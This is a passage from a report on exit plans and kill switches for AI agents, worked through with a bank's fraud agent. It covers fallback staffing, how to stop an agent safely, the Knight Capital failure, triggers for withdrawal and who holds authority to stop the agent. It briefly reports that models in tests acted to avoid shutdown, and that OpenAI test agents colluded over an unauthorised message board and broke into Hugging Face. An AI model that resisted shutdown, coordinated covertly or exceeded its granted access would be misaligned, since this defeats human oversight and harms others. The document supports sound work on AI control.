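Suppose the fraud agent handles 4,000 alerts a day, of which 1,200 are urgent because a customer can't pay or a thief may still have access. The bank withdraws the agent and puts 120 trained people on duty each day, three times the 40 investigators in the earlier examples. Checking a decision takes ten minutes when the agent has gathered the evidence, but working a whole case by hand, including phoning the customer, takes about 45, so each person completes ten a day.

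Together the 120 people handle 1,200 alerts a day, exactly enough for the urgent ones. The other 2,800 go unhandled, so after ten days the backlog is 28,000. A replacement agent then starts and can handle 5,000 alerts a day. Because 4,000 new ones keep arriving, it clears only 1,000 old ones a day and takes 28 days to catch up, which is 38 days after the interruption began. If the 120 people stay on to help, the backlog is gone in 13 days, so the bank shouldn't send them back to their old jobs as soon as the replacement works.

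Now suppose that lost practice cuts each person's output by 30%. The team handles 840 alerts a day and misses 360 urgent ones. If the bank's impact tolerance allows no more than 1,000 overdue urgent alerts, the bank is within the limit on day two, with 720 overdue, and over it on day three, with 1,080.

The same calculation works for any agent:

- **Daily staff capacity** = people on duty × cases each person used to complete × (1 − share of output lost)
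- **Backlog** = days without the agent × (new cases per day − daily staff capacity)
- **Days to clear it** = backlog ÷ (replacement's daily capacity − new cases per day)
- **Urgent cases missed per day** = new urgent cases per day − daily staff capacity
- **Days until the tolerance is reached** = overdue urgent cases allowed ÷ urgent cases missed per day

The formulas assume that staff always deal with urgent cases first and that there is more work than they can handle. If the replacement can handle no more cases than arrive, the backlog never clears. The table applies the formulas to a ten-day interruption. In the last two rows, a simple rule settles 2,000 non-urgent alerts a day by letting small payments through.

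| Situation | Alerts staff handle per day | Urgent alerts missed per day | Backlog after ten days | Days to clear | Tolerance breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full skill | 1,200 | 0 | 28,000 | 28 | No |
| 10% of staff absent | 1,080 | 120 | 29,200 | 30 | Day 9 |
| 30% loss of output | 840 | 360 | 31,600 | 32 | Day 3 |
| Full skill, simple rule | 1,200 | 0 | 8,000 | 8 | No |
| 30% loss, simple rule | 840 | 360 | 11,600 | 12 | Day 3 |

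A plan that looks adequate in the first row has no margin. To stay within the tolerance for ten days, the bank can miss at most 100 urgent alerts a day, so illness, rusty skills and everything else combined can reduce the team's output by no more than about 8%. Speed matters as much as headcount, because if nobody is ready to work on the first day, 1,200 urgent alerts go unanswered and the bank breaches its tolerance that day.

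The 30% loss is an assumption. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about 21% in relative terms, but that measures what they missed, not how fast they worked. Investigators who had lost some skill might close alerts at the old speed and let more thieves through, and this would not show up in the backlog. The formulas also treat an alert's urgency as fixed. In practice, some alerts the bank set aside on day one will be urgent by day ten, because the customer has gone a week and a half without a card.

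### Keeping people able to do the work

Regular unassisted work is the most direct remedy. The bank could send 5% of alerts, or 200 a day, to people without showing them the agent's assessment. That is a day's work for 20 people, so each of the 120 would practice one day in six. The bank could also use this work to keep measuring how many cases a person can complete.

The Polish study suggests that practice alone may not be enough. After AI was introduced, the doctors did 648 examinations without it and 734 with it, so nearly half of their work was still unaided. If Budzyń and colleagues are right that AI caused the decline, that much practice didn't prevent it. Investigators may also need feedback, such as being told later which of their decisions were wrong.

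Rotation spreads the skill among more people. Staff from other teams could return to fraud work for a week every few months, which would also keep their accounts and permissions active. The Finnish accounting firm did the opposite when it put one person in charge of everyone's knowledge. At least two experts should know the unusual cases, and they should write down every task the agent performs, including those nobody asked it to do. An organisation that expects to hire the provider's consultants instead is prepared only for a planned exit.

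Drills test whether people, skill, records and tools work together. The bank could run one by handing part of the live work to investigators, who would start from the saved list of open cases. The drill should include some night staff, some strange cases and some old alerts whose correct answers the bank knows, so that it can check for mistakes as well as count finished cases. If each person completes seven cases a day instead of ten, the formula shows that the bank needs 172 people on duty to cover the urgent alerts. The bank may then decide that keeping so many spare staff costs too much and choose a different fallback.

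Changing how the AI helps people could also preserve some skill. In the *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) experiment, people who got feedback on their own use of an AI assistant handed less of their thinking to it. The feedback may protect learning, but it didn't make them better at working alone than people who had never had AI. Staff under time pressure will ignore a helpful feature unless managers make time for it, just as the accounting program's explanations went unused. An agent that acts alone may have no user to give feedback to, so this remedy suits assistants better.

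Reduced service instead cuts the amount of work. Hospitals do this when they postpone routine operations during an outage. The bank in the table lets small payments through unchecked, which cuts the time to clear the backlog from 28 days to eight. If 1% of those 2,000 payments were thefts averaging £80, the rule would cost about £1,600 a day, which is probably cheaper than the staff to check them. But it doesn't help with urgent alerts, so a team that has lost 30% of its output still breaches the tolerance on day three.

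The bank has to choose these reductions in advance. Someone must have the authority to put them into effect, lawyers must confirm that the bank may skip those checks, and staff need to know what to tell customers. The bank also needs a rule for ending the reduced service, since criminals will eventually notice that small payments go through unchecked.

### Work that people can no longer do

Some work may now be more than any realistic number of people could do. If an agent does such work, training and drills to prepare people to take it back are a waste of money.

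The objection is weakest when volume is the only difficulty. Handling all 4,000 alerts by hand would take 400 people on duty each day, which is expensive, but banks have run larger operations. However, the volume of work tends to grow when the work is cheap. Once an alert costs almost nothing to check, the bank may set its systems to raise 40,000 a day, and a manual team would then need 4,000 people. The military's reported pace of a thousand potential targets a day in Iran may be an example of this growth. For such work, the bank should ask which of the 40,000 alerts it would have checked before it had the agent, because people may be able to cover those.

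Extra staff don't help if each decision must be made faster than a person can make it. An investigator who needs 45 minutes can't decide on an instant payment before it leaves the account. The bank would have to hold suspicious payments for several hours, use a fixed rule or stop offering instant payments for a while. People would still have to choose among those options and deal with the customers affected.

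The hardest work to take back is work that nobody understands. Engineers could in principle read every line of a program that a coding agent wrote and maintained, but they might need months to learn it, and the program may fail in the first week after the agent is withdrawn. Drills can't restore knowledge that no one in the organisation ever had, so a credible plan would have to require people to review and understand the most important code as the agent writes it. This gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

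An organisation can reasonably decide not to rely on people as its main fallback. It then needs another model or simpler software that it has tested, and a smaller service that people can run if that fails too. If none of these would keep an important business service within its impact tolerance, the organisation has found a limit on how much of that service it can safely give to the agent.

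## How can a running agent be stopped without causing damage?

Even with a good fallback ready, a bank can do damage while switching the old agent off. A kill switch halts an agent quickly, for example by ending its processes or cutting its access to other systems, while an exit plan keeps the work going afterwards. Without an exit plan, stopping the fraud agent could leave 4,000 alerts a day with nobody to handle them. A bank could also have 120 trained investigators waiting but no reliable way to stop the agent from blocking cards. The OCC's resilience component covers both problems, but many controls address only one.

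### Do banks have kill switches?

*72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, June 2026) reports on a survey that supports a weaker claim than the headline. For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), the information and software company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals in April, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Regulatory reporting of AI failures came first with 37.83%, followed by kill-switch protocols with 34.35%, for a total of 72%. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for deliberate attacks on the AI.

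Each percentage counts people who named that area as their bank's weakest. A respondent could choose the kill switch even if their bank had a tested one, provided the other three areas were in better shape, or choose reporting even if their bank had no kill switch. Several respondents may also have worked for the same bank. Wolters Kluwer's (2026) press release interprets the 34.35% as meaning that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", but the question asked only which area was weakest. The survey does show that about a third of these respondents considered stopping a model their bank's weakest point, which is still worrying.

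In answer to another question, 21.30% of respondents chose the lack of an exit strategy as the structural dependency that posed the highest systemic risk to the bank's AI operations. Far more chose dependence on outside data.

### Finding every copy and its owner

An orderly stop begins with a list of what is running. "The fraud agent" may be twelve copies sharing the work, a test copy an engineer forgot, and an older version serving one overseas branch. For each copy, the bank needs to know where it runs, what it can access, and who is responsible for it.

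The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity. It also recommends that organisations keep a trusted registry of these identities, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and have their systems refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. That last rule stops a forgotten copy of an agent from carrying on unnoticed, because the copy loses access as soon as it tries to do something.

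A registry is harder to keep accurate when agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see these sub-agents. The bank therefore has to record which agent created each one, or it may stop the parent agent and leave its sub-agents running.

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets technology standards for Australia's federal government, added requirements for agents to its AI standard on 4 June. Its *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires government agencies to make people accountable for their agents' decisions. Its *Monitor* recommends a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running and keeps an audit trail.

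The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued the final version of its AI guidelines on 7 October, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Bird & Bird's *Singapore* reports that, besides the inventory, the draft called for controls that continue through decommissioning. Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore published AI risk management operationalisation handbook* shows the expectations on oversight taking effect in October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls a year later.

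### Stopping new work and clearing the old

Next, the bank sends new alerts to the fallback and lets the agent finish those it has already started. The bank can estimate how many are in progress by multiplying the rate at which alerts arrive by the time each one takes. The fraud agent receives almost three alerts a minute. If each takes two minutes, the agent has about six in progress at any moment and will finish them within about two minutes.

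Other agents take far longer to finish. Suppose one collects documents for disputed payments, receives 50 new cases a day and spends four days on each. It would have about 200 cases in progress, and the bank may not want to wait four days for it to finish them.

For each unfinished task, the bank can let the agent finish, reverse what it has done or hand the task to someone else. Letting it finish is simplest if the bank still trusts the agent. Reversal works for a card block, which staff can lift, but not for an email that a customer has already read. A handover works only if the new owner can see exactly what the agent has done so far.

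### A half-completed payment

That last condition matters most when an agent is moving money, as agents already do. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes firms applying safeguards to agents that make routine payments within preset limits.

Suppose an agent pays a £40,000 supplier invoice in four steps. It checks the invoice, reserves the money, sends the payment instruction, and marks the invoice as paid once the payment system confirms. If the agent stops partway through, the step it reached determines what staff should do.

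| Where the agent stopped | What has happened | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| After checking the invoice | No money has moved | Return the invoice to the queue |
| After reserving the money | The money is tied up but still in the account | Send the payment or release the money |
| After sending the instruction, before any reply | The supplier may or may not have been paid | Ask the payment system before doing anything else |
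| After confirmation, before updating the invoice | The supplier has the money, but the invoice looks unpaid | Mark the invoice as paid |

In the last two cases, whoever takes over sees an invoice that looks unpaid and may pay it again. Giving each payment a unique reference guards against this if the payment system rejects any second instruction with the same reference. The fallback must reuse the original reference, so the bank has to store it somewhere other than the agent's memory.

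### Scheduled jobs and credentials

Even after the bank ends an agent's processes, a scheduled job or a message from another system may start the agent again. The bank has to cancel these jobs and messages, end any sub-agents, and then revoke the agent's credentials, meaning the keys, tokens and passwords it uses to enter other systems.

If several agents share a key, the bank can't revoke it without stopping all of them. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket therefore recommends giving each agent its own key. He advises revoking the key on the issuing provider's platform. Deleting the bank's own copy would leave the key valid for anyone with another copy.

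Revoking an agent's permissions may not take effect immediately. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that keeps using permissions its systems checked only at start-up. They recommend checking permission at every request and using credentials that expire when the job is done. Expiry also deals with credentials that staff forget to revoke. During an orderly stop, though, a credential that expires too early could leave a payment half-finished, so the bank should keep the necessary credentials valid until the agent has cleared its work.

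Standards for managing agents' identities are still at an early stage. In February, NIST published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the tools it considers include the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, a standard for automatically creating and closing accounts across many systems. A bank could use this standard to close the fraud agent's accounts in twenty systems without visiting each one. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and is planning a project to demonstrate the approach.

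Other firms may also need to know that an agent has lost its authority. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore will develop a common "know your agent" protocol that lets financial firms check the identity and authority of customers' agents. If banks repeated the check for every transaction, a company that withdrew its payment agent's authority could rely on them to refuse the agent's payments.

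In tests, some models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced, so an organisation must be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. The kill switch therefore belongs in the systems that run the agent and issue its credentials, and the agent should have no permission to change those systems.

### Systems that wait for the agent's output

Other software may come to depend on an agent without anyone planning it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent whose output other agents gradually come to rely on. If the agent stops responding, one system may wait indefinitely, another may send the same request hundreds of times, and a third may treat the lack of a warning as approval. If the bank's payment system treated the lack of a warning that way, stopping the fraud agent would let every suspicious payment through.

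The bank has to redirect each of these systems to the fallback. In an orderly stop, it should do this before cutting off the agent's access, as the industry education site NHI Management Group also recommends. People need notice too. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires Australian government agencies to tell staff, partners and users when an AI system will retire and what will replace it. Agencies must also identify what depends on the system and any alternatives they need to keep the service running. These requirements bring a shutdown procedure close to an exit plan, although Statement 40 doesn't limit how long the service may stop or require agencies to test the alternatives.

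### Checking the records and confirming the stop

Staff then compare the agent's log with the records of the systems it acted on. If the agent logged 212 card blocks and the card system shows 215, three customers may have blocked cards that nobody knows about. The card system is the better evidence because it shows what happened to the customer.

The bank also has to confirm that nothing is still acting. It can compare the registry with the processes running on its computers and set an alert for any attempt to use a revoked key, which could reveal a forgotten job. The bank has to keep monitoring for at least the longest interval between scheduled runs, because a single day of logs can miss a job that runs on the first of each month.

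The bank should not delete anything until then. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* requires government agencies to keep the records they need for later audits and inquiries, including those created during the retirement, and to wipe the servers and storage they are retiring. The same agency's *Decommission* extends the clean-up to each agent's memory, tools and logs. An engineer who started with the wiping could destroy the records, so a written procedure should require copying them beforehand.

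The bank would want to keep the agent's instructions, model version, logs, memory, permissions and list of unfinished tasks. How long it keeps them depends on the law, and privacy rules may require it to delete some customer data sooner. If the agent misbehaved, investigators need a copy of its memory as it was at the time, but the replacement agent shouldn't use that copy.

### When to halt at once

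An orderly stop can take hours or days, and the agent keeps working for part of that time. An immediate halt is better when that extra work is likely to do more harm than abandoning tasks halfway. Suppose it takes half an hour to redirect the fraud agent's alerts, during which it makes about 83 more decisions. If the agent is performing normally and gets 1% of them wrong, the delay adds less than one mistake on average. If a fault makes it block every card it sees, about 83 more customers have their cards blocked during the delay, while an immediate halt would leave only about six alerts half-finished.

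The case for halting at once is also strong when an attacker may control the agent, or when nobody can explain what it's doing. Staff then change the order of the steps, cutting the agent's credentials and ending its processes before they sort out the unfinished tasks. For this to happen quickly, someone on duty must already have the authority to order it.

As a middle course, the bank can take away the agent's permission to block cards or send payments but let it keep reading records and writing handover notes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. A partial restriction like this works well when the bank isn't sure anything is wrong, because a false alarm does little harm. It isn't enough if an attacker controls the agent, which could still leak whatever it can read.

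### What counts as a safe state

The AI Act requires that a stop button bring a high-risk system to a safe state, but it does not specify what that state is. Doing nothing is safe for an agent that drafts reports, whereas inaction by many other agents only shifts the harm from some people to others.

| Work | Unsafe way to stop | Safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud alerts | Every payment goes through unchecked | A fixed rule holds large payments, and investigators review blocked cards |
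| Supplier payments | Staff resend payments whose status they don't know | No new payments go out until staff have checked those in progress |
| Share trading | Orders stay open with nobody watching | Traders cancel open orders and manage the shares already bought or sold |
| Software maintenance | A half-installed change stays in the live system | A version that engineers have tested with today's systems keeps running |
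| Customer service | Chats end without explanation | Customers get a message, and a person receives the conversation |
| Cyber defence | The agent's blocks on attackers disappear with it | The blocks stay in place while analysts take over |

An organisation has to choose these states when it designs the agent, because the engineer stopping it won't have time to work them out. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Design* requires Australian government agencies to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and to map each switch to operational controls. For the fraud agent, the map could show that one switch stops new alerts, another removes the power to block cards, and a third shuts the agent down. It could also show what has to start in the agent's place.

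### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012, partly because it had never finished removing a piece of old software. The software followed fixed rules and wasn't an AI agent, but this is one of the clearest documented cases of a stop going wrong. The details come from a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying most of the findings.

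Knight used an automatic router that sent customers' share orders to the market and could split one order into several smaller ones. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete, so if it ran, it would keep sending orders.

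In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recognised when customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information, so it kept trading. This is the same problem as the half-completed payment, on a huge scale. The system repeats a transaction because it has no record that the transaction is done.

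Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg and kept receiving orders with the flag set, so removing the new code spread the fault to them, and more orders activated Power Peg.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. When it stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. Stopping the router didn't bring Knight to a safe state, because the firm still held those positions, and it lost over $460 million on them. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

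Knight had missed a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. That account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the position exceeded it.

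The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned, and that its technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, the staff looked for the cause while the router kept sending orders. Halting the router immediately would have been better, since the losses were growing by the minute and nobody understood why.

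### Testing the stop itself

A simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the event, according to the SEC. But Knight wouldn't have learned from it what would happen if staff removed the new code, because that depended on old code the firm hadn't tested for years. Going back to an earlier version is standard advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend being able to return an agent to a version known to behave well, and the Digital Transformation Agency lists automatic rollbacks among its fail-safes. At Knight, an automatic rollback could have repeated the staff's mistake faster. An old version is safe only if it still works with current data, settings and connected systems, and the bank can find out only by trying it.

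The bank could begin by practising on a copy of the fraud agent in a test environment, where it can't affect real customers. The testers would give the copy unfinished alerts, a payment request that has had no reply, a forgotten scheduled job and a key that it shares with another agent, and then ask the staff on duty to stop it. They would record how many minutes passed before its last action, how many tasks had a status nobody could determine and anything that restarted overnight. Staff should practise both the immediate halt and the orderly stop, because the two have their steps in a different order.

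The next test would stop the live agent during a quiet hour, with the fallback running. The bank should also practise switching the agent back on, since many stops are temporary. When the agent restarts, a scheduler may start all the missed jobs at once.

Tests also need a clean ending. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with artificial data. One of its trading desks went on using that data by mistake when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded with narrow fixes, such as adding a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. It didn't ask whether its other systems could send orders by mistake, and the router failed ten months later.

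## When must the plan exist, who decides to use it, and what is it worth?

An organisation can arrange its exit most cheaply before it relies on the agent. In the fraud agent's first month, the bank's investigators still know the work and their old screens still function, so going back might cost a few shifts of overtime. Two years later the agent may be deeply embedded, and going back would be slow and expensive. But in the first month hardly anyone sees a reason to spend money on leaving, because the provider looks healthy and the savings are just starting to appear.

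*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) expresses this pattern as a formula. The benefit of handing work to AI is its success rate divided by its cost, plus a bonus that grows as more people adopt it. People gain at first because the AI saves them so much effort. As adoption grows, the success rate falls because errors go unnoticed and people lose the ability to spot them. The formula is theoretical, so it explains how good early results can mislead but doesn't show how fast the decline would be.

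### Collingridge's dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to alter how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Later everyone could see the pollution, but the car had become what Collingridge called entrenched, meaning that other technologies depended on it and changing it required changing many of them too.

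Collingridge thought control was still possible. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct, and keeping alternatives open. When nobody knew what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs. A bank that followed this advice would rent its agent by the month and wait before rebuilding the whole alert process around it.

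Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that Collingridge's own argument leaves no way to work out how much to spend on it. If nobody can predict a new technology's harms, nobody can tell whether they will be bad enough to justify the expense. An organisation that spends too much on flexibility may also fail to achieve what it wanted the technology for. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and that his criteria, taken seriously, could stop new technology altogether. As a compromise, Croy proposes making sure that some of the options under development are easy to correct, without requiring this of all of them.

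Since 1980, control of new technologies has been more successful than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that control has worked fairly well where a new technology causes harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting a known pollutant. It has also worked where engineers could build in several layers of precaution, as in civil aviation.

Withdrawing an agent is largely a familiar problem. A bank can't foresee what mistakes its fraud agent will make in three years, but it already knows that suppliers go bankrupt, governments ban products and developers retire models. It doesn't have to predict which will happen, because trained investigators would help in all three cases. Waiting also has a drawback that Collingridge's dilemma leaves out. The bank knows most about doing the work without the agent just before the agent starts, and will probably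 know less each year after that.

### Five checkpoints

Croy's question about how much to spend is easier to answer if the bank spends in stages, as its dependence on the agent grows. Each decision in this table makes the agent harder to withdraw, so each is a natural point to ask for evidence.

| Before the bank... | It should have | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| buys the agent | An estimate of how long a stressed exit would take, and contract terms that allow it | Renegotiate or choose another supplier |
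| uses it on live alerts | A way to stop it that duty staff have practised, and a fixed rule ready to start | Keep the agent in shadow mode |
| cuts investigators | A timed drill showing how many alerts the remaining staff can handle | Keep the posts |
| widens the agent's permissions | A new test of the stop and the fallback with the wider permissions | Leave the permissions alone |
| switches off the old system | A fallback that has handled live work without it | Keep paying for the old system |

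Bank supervisors already expect planning to start before the contract is signed. The bank needs the later checkpoints because its first estimate is mostly guesswork, and it can measure the real times only once the agent is working. The order of the checkpoints may vary, since many organisations will widen an agent's permissions before they cut any staff.

Dependence can also grow in steps too small to trigger a checkpoint. A team may raise the agent's refund limit by £50 every month, or leave posts empty as people resign, without anyone deciding to cut staff. The bank can set cumulative limits to catch this. It might repeat the drill whenever the team has shrunk by 10% since the last one, or the share of alerts the agent closes alone has risen by ten percentage points.

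The workload can creep up in the same way. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle", in which planners build more power stations because they expect demand to grow, and demand then grows because energy is plentiful. Buying spare capacity for the fraud agent could similarly increase the number of alerts.

### Does the whole response fit within the tolerance?

The PRA's *Impact tolerances* requires every tolerance to include a measure of time, and gives 24 hours as an example. A bank can check its response against that limit with a simple sum:

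time to detect + time to decide + time to stop + time to take over ≤ impact tolerance

Suppose the fraud agent starts blocking honest customers' cards. The bank needs 4 hours to notice, 6 to decide what to do, 2 to stop the agent and 36 to get the fallback working, for a total of 48 hours, twice the 24-hour tolerance. An instant kill switch would spare some customers a blocked card, but it would only cut the total to 46 hours. Even if the bank also noticed and decided at once, the 36 hours needed to get the fallback working would exceed the tolerance.

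If staff begin preparing the fallback at the first alarm, while managers are still deciding, the total falls slightly, to 40 hours. It falls much further, to 16 hours, if staff can put a fixed rule in place within 4 hours as a temporary measure and leave the full replacement for later. As before, this works only if the tolerance allows for the legitimate payments that the rule will block.

When to start counting depends on what went wrong. If the agent misbehaves, customers are harmed from the first wrong decision onward, so all four times count. If the provider gives a week's notice, the agent can keep working while the bank decides and prepares, and the disruption begins only when the agent stops. If the provider cuts off access without warning, the agent has already stopped, and the bank will probably notice within minutes. The bank should add up the times separately for each case.

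The PRA expects tolerances to apply at peak times, so the bank should use the times it would achieve on a Saturday night in December, when the manager who must decide may be asleep. It also tells firms to assume a disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability when setting the tolerance. A bank therefore can't justify a longer tolerance by arguing that its provider is unlikely to fail. But the PRA accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example if the firm can't trust the data. A bank that reaches hour 23 shouldn't switch a suspect agent back on just to meet the deadline.

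### What should trigger a decision?

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the takeover. If a takeover needs 36 hours and the tolerance is 24, the bank must start it at least 12 hours before access ends, so it can't wait for the provider's insolvency to become official. A missed payment to creditors or a failed attempt to raise money should start the preparations. The bank can then decide to leave when it has stronger evidence.

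Bans can arrive suddenly too, but a bill, a lawsuit or a public quarrel with the government may give some warning. An order may also reach the bank through the developer. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Under such a law, a bank that had done nothing wrong could lose its agent within hours.

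A price increase rarely requires an emergency withdrawal. The bank could decide in advance to seek bids from other suppliers if the price rises 25% at renewal, which leaves time for a planned exit.

Declining quality is harder to detect than the other triggers because the number of errors varies even when quality is steady. Suppose the agent normally gets 5% of alerts wrong and investigators recheck 200 a day. They would expect 10 errors a day, but 14 wouldn't be unusual. Over a week, they would recheck 1,400 alerts and expect 70 errors, and chance alone would rarely produce more than about 95. If the true error rate rose to 7%, the weekly count would reach 95 in about two weeks out of three. The bank could therefore take a week or more to notice a moderate decline, however carefully its investigators worked. Rechecking more alerts each day would shorten the delay.

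If one copy of a model behaves unsafely, every copy is suspect, because they share the same weights. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on error-prone AI agents to analyse the records. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, so copies don't always behave alike. Still, stopping one agent would have achieved little while hundreds of others continued the attack. A bank in that position would have to suspend everything that ran on the model,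 and it couldn't use another copy as the fallback.

The incident also shows how long detection can take when the right people don't hear about a fault. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, the day a security alert started its investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. These were internal tests with reduced safeguards, so they don't predict how often business agents will misbehave. But a bank should measure detection time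 up to when someone with the authority to stop the agent learns of the fault.

### Who should have the authority?

After the incident, OpenAI set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A default like this limits the time to decide, and in the 48-hour example it would save five and a half hours.

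A bank could divide authority over its fraud agent by how easily it can reverse each decision. Any trained person on duty could suspend the agent. A senior manager would decide whether to withdraw it for good, and someone outside the team that runs it would have to approve a restart. The duty staff need to know that they may suspend the agent on incomplete evidence.

How much evidence they need depends on the costs. Suppose that, with a good fallback, a needless halt costs £50,000 in overtime and delays, while a real fault left running overnight costs £1 million. If halting would prevent that loss, it is cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5%. Without a fallback, the same halt might cost £400,000, and staff would need to be 40% sure. A bank with a good fallback can therefore justify stopping its agent much sooner.

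Managers may still delay. One possible reason is sunk cost, meaning money that the organisation has already spent and can't recover. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw found that people invested more in a failing choice if they had made it themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people, who divided an imaginary $20 million between two parts of a company. Participants who had made an earlier investment choice themselves gave the division chosen earlier roughly $10 million, compared with $8 million from those who had inherited the choice. But people gave less after bad results than after good ones, whereas Staw had found the opposite. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no sign of the effect among 365 people.

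This is a weak basis for assuming that executives can't admit a mistake. But the usual remedy, having someone other than the original buyer decide whether to continue, takes few resources. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested it in a working organisation and found conditional support, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*.

Managers' own interests may matter more than psychology. The head of card operations may have promised savings that depend on the agent and may no longer have the staff to work without it. That person knows best what a withdrawal would disrupt and should advise on it, but has a strong incentive to treat each fault as minor. Some Pentagon staff delayed removing Claude because they preferred it to the alternatives.

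Fear of disruption also encourages delay. If a duty manager halts the agent, everyone sees the queue that afternoon and knows who caused it. If the manager waits, customers may suffer more, but colleagues will probably blame the agent or its provider. The bank can reduce this fear by promising in advance not to punish anyone for halting the agent once a trigger is met, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

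### What is an exit worth?

Suppose a standby costs £2 million a year and would prevent a £60 million loss if the agent suddenly became unavailable. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss, about 3.3% a year, or once in thirty years. If the bank thinks a sudden outage is more likely than that, the standby pays for itself on average. Over ten years, a 3.3% annual risk amounts to about a 29% chance of at least one outage.

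The calculation assumes that the standby works perfectly. If it prevented only half the loss, the break-even probability would double to 6.7%. Testing therefore has a financial justification, because an untested standby costs nearly as much as a tested one and may prevent much less of the loss.

The probability is very uncertain, because major AI providers have too short a history for anyone to calculate how often they fail, and bans depend on politics. If a bank's experts put the annual risk anywhere between 1% and 10%, the standby prevents an average loss of between £600,000 and £6 million a year. It is worth buying at once at the top of that range but not at the bottom. Croy's objection to Collingridge applies here, since the bank has to make some prediction before it can decide how much safety to pay for. It can at least check which of the experts' assumptions would change the decision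 if they were wrong.

The £60 million also covers only the bank's own losses. Customers who can't pay for food or travel lose too, as do the shops that would have sold to them. If these losses came to another £40 million, the break-even probability for society would be 2%. A bank that considered only its own money would therefore spend too little. Customers have no say in the decision, and Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology affects or give them influence over it.

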